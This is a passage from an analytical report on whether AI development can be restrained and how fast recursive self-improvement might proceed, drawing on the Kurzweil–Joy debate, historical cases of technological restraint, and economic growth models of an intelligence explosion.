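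Joy's account of the danger makes his remedy harder to apply. If a small group can do the work with knowledge alone, inspectors have nowhere obvious to look. This problem is serious for genetics but has so far been less serious for AI, where Roussel and colleagues could assume that only a few states have the computing infrastructure to compete. AI, which leads most directly to superintelligence, may therefore be the easiest of Joy's three technologies to inspect, at least while it needs so much hardware.

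### Kurzweil's replies

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) answered that fields like nanotechnology are the sum of many small projects. Engineers in every industry make parts smaller for their own reasons, and nanotechnology is where this leads. A year later he made the same point about intelligent machines, saying that tens of thousands of projects were advancing them. At his own speech-recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last. The previous version sold for perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company couldn't even give away one that was two generations old. Every step was harmless and profitable, so a regulator would struggle to say which one to forbid. This is a good argument against banning intelligent software in general, but a weaker one against banning the few largest systems, because thousands of small projects can contribute to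 a technology that only a handful of organisations can build at full scale.

Kurzweil also argued that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". This is Vinge's competition argument applied to commerce, and it holds only for whoever stops alone. If everyone stopped, people would lose the medicines and wealth that progress would have brought. That loss could be enormous, but it would not leave any country vulnerable to a rival. Kurzweil did not believe everyone would stop. In 2001 he wrote that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to halt the progression towards intelligent machines.

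He next replied that banning a broad field would only drive it underground, where the work would continue without ethics or regulation and the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have all the expertise. He may be right about who would be left doing the work, but his argument fits badly with his explanation of why the work advances so fast. He attributes progress to open competition, paying customers and millions of small improvements that others can build on. An underground laboratory would have no sales and few colleagues, and would have to get its computers without attracting attention. Its work might be more dangerous, but would probably be much slower, and some projects would be impossible. Driving research underground would then delay superintelligence, but if anyone did eventually build it, they would be worse people.

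Three years later, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told a US House committee that nobody could give up nanotechnology without giving up essentially all technology, and that this would take a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario", at odds with American values. This is an objection to the harm a ban would do, and it does not show that a ban would fail. It even implies that a sufficiently repressive government might succeed, and a government with that much control would also leave little room for underground development. The two replies work together only as a dilemma, in which people evade a mild ban and a strict one destroys freedom. The dilemma is weaker if a ban can be narrow, covering something rare and conspicuous enough for inspectors to find without watching everybody.

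Kurzweil accepted narrow bans, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, and said that he and Joy differed only over how broad relinquishment should be. His example was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute, under which nanotechnologists would not build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Another proposal would forbid replicators that carry their own copying instructions. Each machine would have to fetch the instructions from a secure central server, whose operators could refuse. By 2003 he admitted that a determined opponent could get round such protections, much as people had stripped the copy protection from music files. He therefore wanted defences to stay ahead of attacks, and argued that broad relinquishment would deprive defenders of the knowledge they needed.

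None of these narrow bans would stop superintelligence, because they restrict self-copying but not intelligence. In 2023, an open letter proposed a limit on intelligence, a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, but Kurzweil refused to sign it. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) called the criterion too vague to be practical and warned that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or nations that didn't. He said he preferred a more tailored approach but did not describe one there.

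### More's objection

The philosopher Max More thought that even Kurzweil's version would restrain only responsible people. In his essay *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), he put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. He argued that six billion people would not agree to give up such large benefits, and that governments had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the most powerful tools to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should speed up technological development.

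More's conclusion depends on the technology favouring defenders. The most advanced knowledge helps against a rival's engineered virus if it leads to a vaccine, but it helps much less against a machine that its own makers can't control. More worried about runaway AI and wanted preventative measures against it, but he thought AI seemed to move further away with every step forward, and he gave the subject little space.

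Near the end of his essay, More wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the right choice, because he valued the search for knowledge and the drive to transcend human limits above mere survival. Joy had assumed that everyone who understood the danger would want to avoid it, but a lasting ban would have to restrain people who understand the danger, accept it and go ahead on principle.

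### Testing the law

Kurzweil applies his law not only to computing but to the whole history of life, in which the first cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that such milestones are a matter of opinion. He also argued that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, and that change as a whole should follow the same pattern. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil had tried to answer the charge that he picked milestones to fit his trend. He plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including one by Modis, and showed that they followed the same trend.

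Fifteen lists of events are no better than one if their compilers all favour recent events. Suppose a historian picks events from 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 years ago, because the recent past is more vivid and better recorded. The gaps between them are 2, 6, 18 and 54 years, so history seems to speed up towards the present. A historian with the same habit in 1900 would have found it speeding up towards 1900. Something similar happened to Henry Adams. In 1904 he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output, which did not continue, and he later extended the law to human thought. Fisher and Severini recount that he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

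Fisher and Severini also call Kurzweil's view teleological, because he treats the growth of order since the Big Bang as the purpose of the universe and the singularity as humanity's destiny. He does write that way, but in 2001 he said that such language described the result, not his reason for expecting it. His reason was economic, and it can be tested separately from his claims about the universe.

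The price of computing is a fairer test, since nobody has to judge which events were important. In the 2024 book Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in roughly 18 years, or one every 16 months. In 2001 he had put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to shorten. Doubling every year would have multiplied computing per dollar by about 260,000 over the same period. It kept growing exponentially, but its growth rate did not keep rising as he had expected.

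Kurzweil's dates slipped accordingly. In 2001 he predicted that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain. The scale on his 2024 chart ends at a million billion for $1,000, so the best machines of 2023 fell short by a factor of at least ten, even after allowing for inflation. At the recent rate, a tenfold improvement takes about four and a half years. An error of that size matters to anyone relying on the date, but it has little bearing on whether the machines will come.

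Kurzweil acknowledged that cheap computing is not the same as intelligence, and in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* he argued over the gap with Michael Dertouzos, of MIT's computer science laboratory. Dertouzos asked whether word processors running on millions of transistors had helped anyone write better than Socrates or Descartes. He said that exponential change does not extend to the people who use the machines. That is a reasonable point about tools, but it doesn't apply to a machine that does the thinking itself. Dertouzos accepted that nobody knew whether such a machine was possible.

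Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a stronger case in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that human-level AI required a deep understanding of human thought, and that research into it runs into a "complexity brake", because the further scientists get, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In Kurzweil's equation, this would mean that the rate at which knowledge grows is no longer proportional to the amount that already exists. If the rate were proportional to the square root of that amount instead, growth would no longer be exponential, and ten times as long would bring only about a hundred times as much knowledge.

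Kurzweil replied within days that the brain's basic design can't be endlessly complicated, because the human genome holds only about 50 million bytes once compressed, and much of the brain repeats the same patterns. He also denied that software was standing still, noting that better algorithms had sped up the solution of one planning problem 43,000-fold over fifteen years, while faster processors had contributed a factor of 1,000, though a single problem is weak evidence about software in general. Developers have since avoided the obstacle that Allen and Greaves had in mind by training systems that write essays and pass bar exams without first working out how the brain does it. The brake may still apply to AI research itself, if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

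### Past shocks and a deliberate stop

Even if Kurzweil's curve is as smooth as he says, it doesn't show that wars and depressions caused no delay. In the first half of the twentieth century, performance doubled every three years, so a complete halt of four years would have reduced later performance by a factor of about two and a half. That is a very small step on a chart that covers some ten powers of ten. The chart also has 49 machines for the whole century, about one every two years, so most of a four-year halt could fall between two points.

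The world wars and the Depression were also not attempts to stop people building computers, and war often helped computing advance. Kurzweil's example of a relay computer is a British wartime code-breaking machine, and his example of a transistor computer is the kind used in the first space launches. His curve therefore shows that computing can advance through disorder, and sometimes because of it. It contains no period in which the leading governments tried to hold computing back, so it cannot show what would happen if they did.

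Kurzweil himself supplied better evidence on that question, although he meant it as a complaint. He told Congress in 2003 that regulation slowed biotechnology "at every step", while the software industry was almost completely unregulated and enormously productive. He said that all gene therapy research stopped temporarily after one patient died in a trial. He also criticised Zambia and Zimbabwe for refusing food aid they badly needed because of fears about genetically modified crops. *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (The Kurzweil Library, 2003) quoted him as saying that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "cannot be stopped". His own examples show governments slowing such work or refusing its products despite considerable harm, but they do not show a permanent stop, and gene therapy research resumed.

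The trend Kurzweil describes would also make a lasting ban harder to enforce. If governments banned the training of large AI systems but let chips keep improving at the recent rate, the price of computing would halve every 16 months. A training run that cost $1 billion when the ban began would cost about $30,000 twenty years later, even if nobody found a better method. Inspectors would need to watch a few large companies at first, but eventually they would have to watch almost anyone with a modest budget. Kurzweil's warnings about underground development and totalitarian control would then be much more realistic. Unless governments also restrained the improvement of chips, the ban would probably only delay these systems.

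## Earlier technologies that were restrained, and some that were not

Vinge and Kurzweil both thought that people would not give up a technology that brings an advantage, while Joy took hope from the treaties against biological weapons. Governments and scientists have tried to restrain several powerful technologies since the Second World War, with very different results. Biologists kept a voluntary pause on gene splicing for seven months, with no known breaches. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons a few months after its leaders approved a huge expansion of their own programme.

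### The gene-splicing pause of 1974–75

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join genes from bacteria to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how another biologist telephoned Berg to warn him against putting such genes into a microbe that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and put off that part of the work.

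Two years later, a new enzyme had made it easy to combine DNA from almost any two organisms. In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria or other cells. No law backed the request, and many scientists resented it, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

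In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should go on with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Watson had signed the call for a pause but now wanted to end it without such strict rules. He later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations.

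The rules lasted longer than the pause. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that paid for most of this research, required airlocks, protective clothing and showers for the most dangerous experiments. For some work, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The agency did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that by 2015 they placed few limits on research.

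The scientists achieved a delay of seven months for two kinds of experiment, followed by a few years of slower work. They meant the pause to be temporary. Most wanted to get back to their experiments, and they hoped that acting first would keep legislators from writing the rules. The field was small, and the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the guidelines. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, adds that the scientists settled the matter before determined opposition had formed. He doubts that the same method would work where people have money at stake or hold irreconcilable moral views.

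The feared danger also turned out to be small. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health from the technology. So nobody knows how long the biologists would have held back if the danger had been real. They could not have found out whether it was real just by waiting, because, as Fredrickson points out, they would eventually have to do the experiments they had ruled out as hazardous to get the answers.

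### A treaty without inspectors

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological warfare off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that they said the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it. Three Soviet scientists at the meeting hid their ties to their country's weapons programme. Fredrickson recalls that at the end, a spokesman for the Soviet delegates told the audience that the scientific community could be united even in a politically divided world.

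The United States announced in November 1969 that it was giving up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain then proposed a treaty banning such weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that the British draft included a ban on research and a right to inspect sites, and that American and Soviet negotiators removed both. Governments signed the treaty in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. The Soviet leadership had approved an expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight plants kept ready for war, which together could begin producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

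Part of the reason was the ambition of Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and he wanted money for genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) repeats a possibly apocryphal remark attributed to him. The party would not pay for ten new medicines, he supposedly said, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The generals, who had the final say, believed the United States was ahead in the arms race and worried about a war with China.

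They also distrusted the American promise. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the United States was still working on biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory in 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. American agencies had encouraged such suspicions until mid-1971 by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the false reports had not affected the decision, but the episode shows how hard it is to prove that a country has stopped.

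This case comes closest to Vinge's prediction that if one side forbids a technology, someone else will get it. The Soviet Union gained surprisingly little by cheating, though, and that is the only reason the country that held back suffered no decisive loss. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents, but the stockpile still consisted of strains without genetic modification. The bombers and sprayers meant to deliver them could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Grace quotes David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, who said that natural organisms remained more promising as weapons than artificial ones.

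The treaty did not stop the Soviet programme or delay it much. The director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, and American and British leaders and officials then raised the programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and denied it. His successor Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia also agreed to open its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and three of the sites were still closed when Leitenberg wrote. The Washington Times (2025) cites a US government report that Russia has an offensive programme that "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one.

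### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer countries than forecasts suggested. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Half a century after 1975, there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up. Maas (2022), in *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, counts dozens of national weapons programmes that governments cancelled voluntarily, and notes that such cases are easy to miss or misread.

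Forecasters tended to count the countries that *could* build a bomb, of which there are many. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations. But many governments had reasons not to build one. West Germany and Japan had American protection, while South Korea and Taiwan came under heavy American pressure to abandon their plans. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear material.

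The inspectors, who work for the International Atomic Energy Agency, have an advantage that nobody had in the biological case. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large industrial plants to produce and leave radioactive traces. At first the inspectors mainly checked material that countries had declared, which let Iraq run a secret enrichment programme until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 the agency's analysts found that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Countries that agreed to a new protocol later gave the agency wider rights, including the right to take samples at undeclared sites.

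That discovery did not stop North Korea, which expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspection raises the chance of catching a cheat, the *p* in the earlier game, but other governments have to impose the penalty *F*, through sanctions or sometimes by force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States later bombed Iranian enrichment sites. Governments may also refuse to help inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* quotes an American complaint about Iran's "continued failure to fully cooperate" with the inspectors' investigations.

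Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons have gone decades without building them. This is strong evidence that governments do not always take a military advantage within their reach. But this restraint limited the spread of a weapon that already existed. Nobody stopped the first two countries from building the bomb, and the two superpowers went on to build tens of thousands. If superintelligence followed the same pattern, only a few countries would have it.

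### Cloned people and edited embryos

In 1996 researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Many countries soon outlawed human cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against it. A company connected with a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned a baby but never produced evidence. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned human, although Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018.

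Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds it notable that countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, even though they have no explicit agreement and the technology could make them more competitive. Nobody inspects fertility clinics for clones, either. Genetic modification may offer a competitive advantage, but cloning is easy to give up because it seems to have little use and the failed pregnancies would horrify almost everyone. A clone of a brilliant physicist would start as a baby, take some twenty years to grow up, and have interests of its own.

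Editing the genes of embryos is more tempting, because it might permanently remove an inherited disease from a family. It might eventually raise intelligence too, a version of Vinge's biological route to the singularity. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had altered to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. He used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. A third child with edited genes was born later. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

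He Jiankui needed only skills and equipment that many laboratories have, not a rare material or a conspicuous plant. His own announcement gave him away, and he seems to have expected praise. The reaction probably deterred others, since no further births from edited embryos had come to light by the end of 2025. But by then the field was reviving. An American start-up, Preventive, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease, and another, Manhattan Genomics, had a similar aim. In May of that year, three professional bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. The US Congress forbids the drug regulator to consider trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it has to renew this ban every year, and a company can look for a more permissive country.

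By the start of 2026, companies were openly exploring embryo editing as a medical product, six years after a man had gone to prison for it. Disgust can fade quickly once a technology helps people. Many commentators condemned test-tube babies before the first was born in 1978, but in vitro fertilisation is now routine. The restraint on cloning could well be permanent, but the restraint on embryo editing seems likely to last only until somebody shows that it is safe.

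### Technologies that nobody took up

The research group AI Impacts has searched for more cases of this kind. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers collect situations where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held off because of possible harm to others. One of them, Jeffrey Heninger, has studied three in detail:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet artificially could be worth $1–10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, but climate scientists and campaigners have blocked most of the research.
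- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety regulation in the United States made new plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. This might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran such a trial until several vaccines already had approval.

Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from the three studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. He thinks social norms are powerful when enforceable rules support them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics would lose its standing among doctors and might not survive. Regulators tend to refuse approval because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something good. Preventing people from using a technology also slows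 its development, because engineers normally learn to build things cheaply by building a lot of them. Scientists have the most influence early in a technology's development. Work on geoengineering was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal defied the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

Grace's list is longer and includes fracking, recreational drugs and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterial infection. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year. She adds that valuable technologies can be neglected even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people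 think. That seems right, although penicillin and the strep A vaccine trials were only delayed.

An obvious objection is that restraint is easy when a technology offers little benefit. Grace acknowledges that weapons of mass destruction may belong on her list only because they "just aren't useful". Korzekwa's biggest reason for doubt is similar. Cooling the planet, for example, would be worth trillions to the world, but no company could collect the money. He can't tell whether the actual incentive in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists human genetic engineering and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but only as plausible cases that nobody there has investigated.

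This objection is a serious problem for the three detailed studies, because Vinge's argument was about advantages that one competitor can keep for itself. It is less of a problem for nuclear weapons, since the country that builds a bomb gets the benefit. Low value makes restraint more likely, but rivalry can lead a country to acquire a weapon even when it isn't very useful. Zilinskas quotes a Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, who said that his country regarded chemical weapons as secondary once it had nuclear ones. It still matched the American arsenal because it could not concede superiority.

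### How AI compares

Four conditions seem to have helped restraint last, though no case had all four: facilities that outsiders can see, inputs that are hard to get, little to gain from cheating, and widespread revulsion.

| | Visible facilities | Scarce inputs | Gain from cheating | Revulsion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No, but the field was small and open | Grants, mostly from one agency | A few months' lead | Some public fear | Short delay, then rules |
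| Biological weapons | No, the work resembles medical research | Few | Modest for a nuclear power | Strong | One side stopped, the other cheated |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Large for a threatened state | Strong against use | Nine owners, most states abstain |
| Human cloning | No | Few | Very small | Very strong | No confirmed case |
| Embryo editing | No | Few | Moderate, perhaps growing | Strong, but fading | Three known births, then a revival |
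| Frontier AI | Yes, but their purpose is hard to see | Advanced chips | Possibly enormous | Weak | Open competition |

AI most resembles nuclear technology in its physical requirements. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) points to the large data centres that AI companies use and to the very few firms that make the best chips and the machines that produce them. Carlsmith, who works for the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks this gives governments real leverage. However, Korzekwa observes that a data centre training a dangerous system may look from the outside like one updating a search engine. In that respect AI is closer to biology, where a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine laboratory. Developers can also copy a finished model, which an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists contrasts with the difficulty of handing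 over nuclear weapons or helping another country build a nuclear programme.

The scarcity may also lessen over time. Physics limits how little uranium or plutonium a bomb can use, but AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a cheat with a tenth of the computing power of a leader who had paused could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since researchers also need computers for their experiments. Even so, a ban that starts like nuclear control could gradually become more like biological control.

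AI differs from all the earlier technologies in how much there is to gain from cheating. Someone who expects to control a superintelligence has more to gain from it than any government ever had from a bomb, while someone who expects it to kill its makers has nothing to gain. Grace compares a machine that would kill its makers to absurd inventions that nobody bothers to build, but says that people might still make it by mistake. As in the earlier game, one government confident of keeping control would be enough to start a race. The Soviet leaders overrated biological weapons and spent two decades on them, but a similar mistake about AI might leave nobody able to correct it.

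AI also provokes little of the revulsion that could support a taboo. People recoil from cloning a child whatever the reason, but they use AI systems every day and many find them helpful. The Bulletin article notes that the same system can help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent, so there is no clear class of AI for people to abhor. The taboo on geoengineering began when the field had few researchers, whereas AI has many, and Korzekwa doubts that a taboo would work on people who have already built careers in it. Opinion could still change after a disaster, as it did with nuclear power after Chernobyl, although Korzekwa warns that such reactions are hard to predict or steer.

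A single failure might matter more with AI than with any of these technologies. Someone who worries about nuclear waste can regard two power stations as roughly twice as bad as one, so a policy that prevents half of them does half the good. Korzekwa points out that one powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case even a ban as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough. Limiting the number of nuclear powers to nine rather than twenty is a success, but an effort to prevent superintelligence altogether would fail if even one emerged.

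Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. He thinks the difficulty of policing research methods might make a pause of several decades unworkable. Restraint on AI would then last longer than the restraint agreed at Asilomar, but much less long than restraint on nuclear weapons. Grace suspects that many people dismiss delays like this because they assume a pause that can't last forever is worthless. Seven months was long enough for the biologists of 1975 to agree on rules, but their problem was far easier.

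## When self-improvement runs away and when it stops

Recursive self-improvement could slow down or stop by itself, even if nobody restrains AI research. I. J. Good expected that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, but each round of improvement might bring smaller gains than the last. Several researchers have used equations from economics to study what determines which of these happens. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, examines those equations in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and argues that the most extreme kind of explosion is harder to achieve than they imply. He does not find this very reassuring, because a much milder speed-up could still be dangerous.

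### The growth equation

Many of the models come down to one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

*A* measures how capable AI systems are, *t* is time, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* rises. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* is the strength of the feedback, or how much research speeds up when the systems doing it improve. If *A* doubles, d*A*/d*t* is multiplied by 2^*r*. When *r* is 1, *A* grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. When *r* is below 1, *A* keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. When *r* is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises, and *A* goes to infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

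Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year. The solution is (1 + *t*/4)² for *r* = 0.5, *e*^(*t*/2) for *r* = 1, and 1/(1 − *t*/4)² for *r* = 1.5.

| Year | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The three paths are hard to tell apart with rough measurements after one year, but they are far apart by year four. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The infinity is a sign that the equation stops describing reality at some point before year four, though *A* could rise very far first.

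The *r* = 0.5 column shows what people usually call a fizzle, but *A* never stops growing. It reaches 100 after 36 years, versus about nine for *r* = 1 and 3.6 for *r* = 1.5. It reaches 1,000 after about 122 years. If superintelligence lay at either level, such a fizzle would delay it by decades or a century but not prevent it. Ord points out that diminishing returns can never halt growth in this family of equations, and that this is an accident of their simple form. Growth does level off under other formulas, as in the earlier example where gains halve with each generation.

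### Where *r* comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed a formula in 1995 for how research produces new technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

*L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* allows for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If *λ* is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about one and a half times as much. The exponent *β* allows for ideas getting harder to find. If *β* is 1, a team of constant size adds the same amount to *A* every year, so each doubling of *A* takes twice as long as the last.

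With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth falls for any *β* above zero. It need not fall if AI systems do the research, because better AI then means more labour. Let *C* be the available computing power and let *A* measure how efficiently AI systems use it. If the systems become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's formula gives

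d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

If *C* stays constant, this is the original equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates when *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning the labour gained from each improvement more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding the next one. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, *r* is 1.2 and growth runs away, but if *β* is 0.8, *r* is 0.8 and growth fizzles.

Ord observes that this derivation describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because *A* counts how many AI researchers a given stock of computers can run. He thinks it may still be useful as a lower bound, since the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more effective.

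### Estimates of the feedback

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and several co-authors have tried to measure the same balance. They divide *λ* by *β* instead of subtracting, and they also call the result *r*. This report calls it the returns ratio to avoid confusion. It exceeds 1 exactly when Ord's exponent does, but the two values usually differ. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, for example, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. The ratio is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles.

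Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate how much the ratio matters. Suppose AI systems have taken over all AI research and the first doubling of software takes a month. With a ratio of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, perhaps not far from the pace of the mid-2020s, before it slows further. With a ratio of 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Without any physical limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months.

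Their evidence comes mainly from the research group Epoch AI, which compared growth in the number of researchers with growth in efficiency. For image recognition, its central estimate of the ratio was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a kind of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson allowed for improvements that these figures leave out and guessed that the ratio was between 1 and 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because the researchers in the data had more and more computing power, while the model holds it constant.

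The estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's 1.4 and double it to 2.8, because a more efficient training method can also produce a more capable system. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because there would be no extra computers for experiments, and to 1.7 because there would be no new, larger scales of hardware on which to discover new methods. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 by assuming that returns will have worsened somewhat by 2030. Even the smallest of these adjustments, 0.5, is larger than the 0.2 that separates the final figure from the line between acceleration and fizzle.

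They accept that the uncertainty is large and use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. They also estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten would. Part of that progress comes from an immediate jump in speed when AI systems take over the research, so progress could be dramatic at first even if it later fizzled.

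Chan, Winter and a large group of other AI researchers and policy specialists have since reached a similar view in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They use central estimates of the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. But two of the three 90 per cent intervals extend well below 1, so the data for those areas are also compatible with self-improvement fizzling out.

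Their averages, 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, give a further reason for doubt. Duplicated effort should keep *λ* at 1 or below, but a value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve. This is probably because computing power grew along with the number of researchers and contributed to the progress. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make the estimates too high for a world where computing power is constant. The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions in the debate as shakier than most people realise. Acceleration after full automation is a serious possibility, but nobody has good grounds for treating the question as settled.

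### Explosions that never reach infinity

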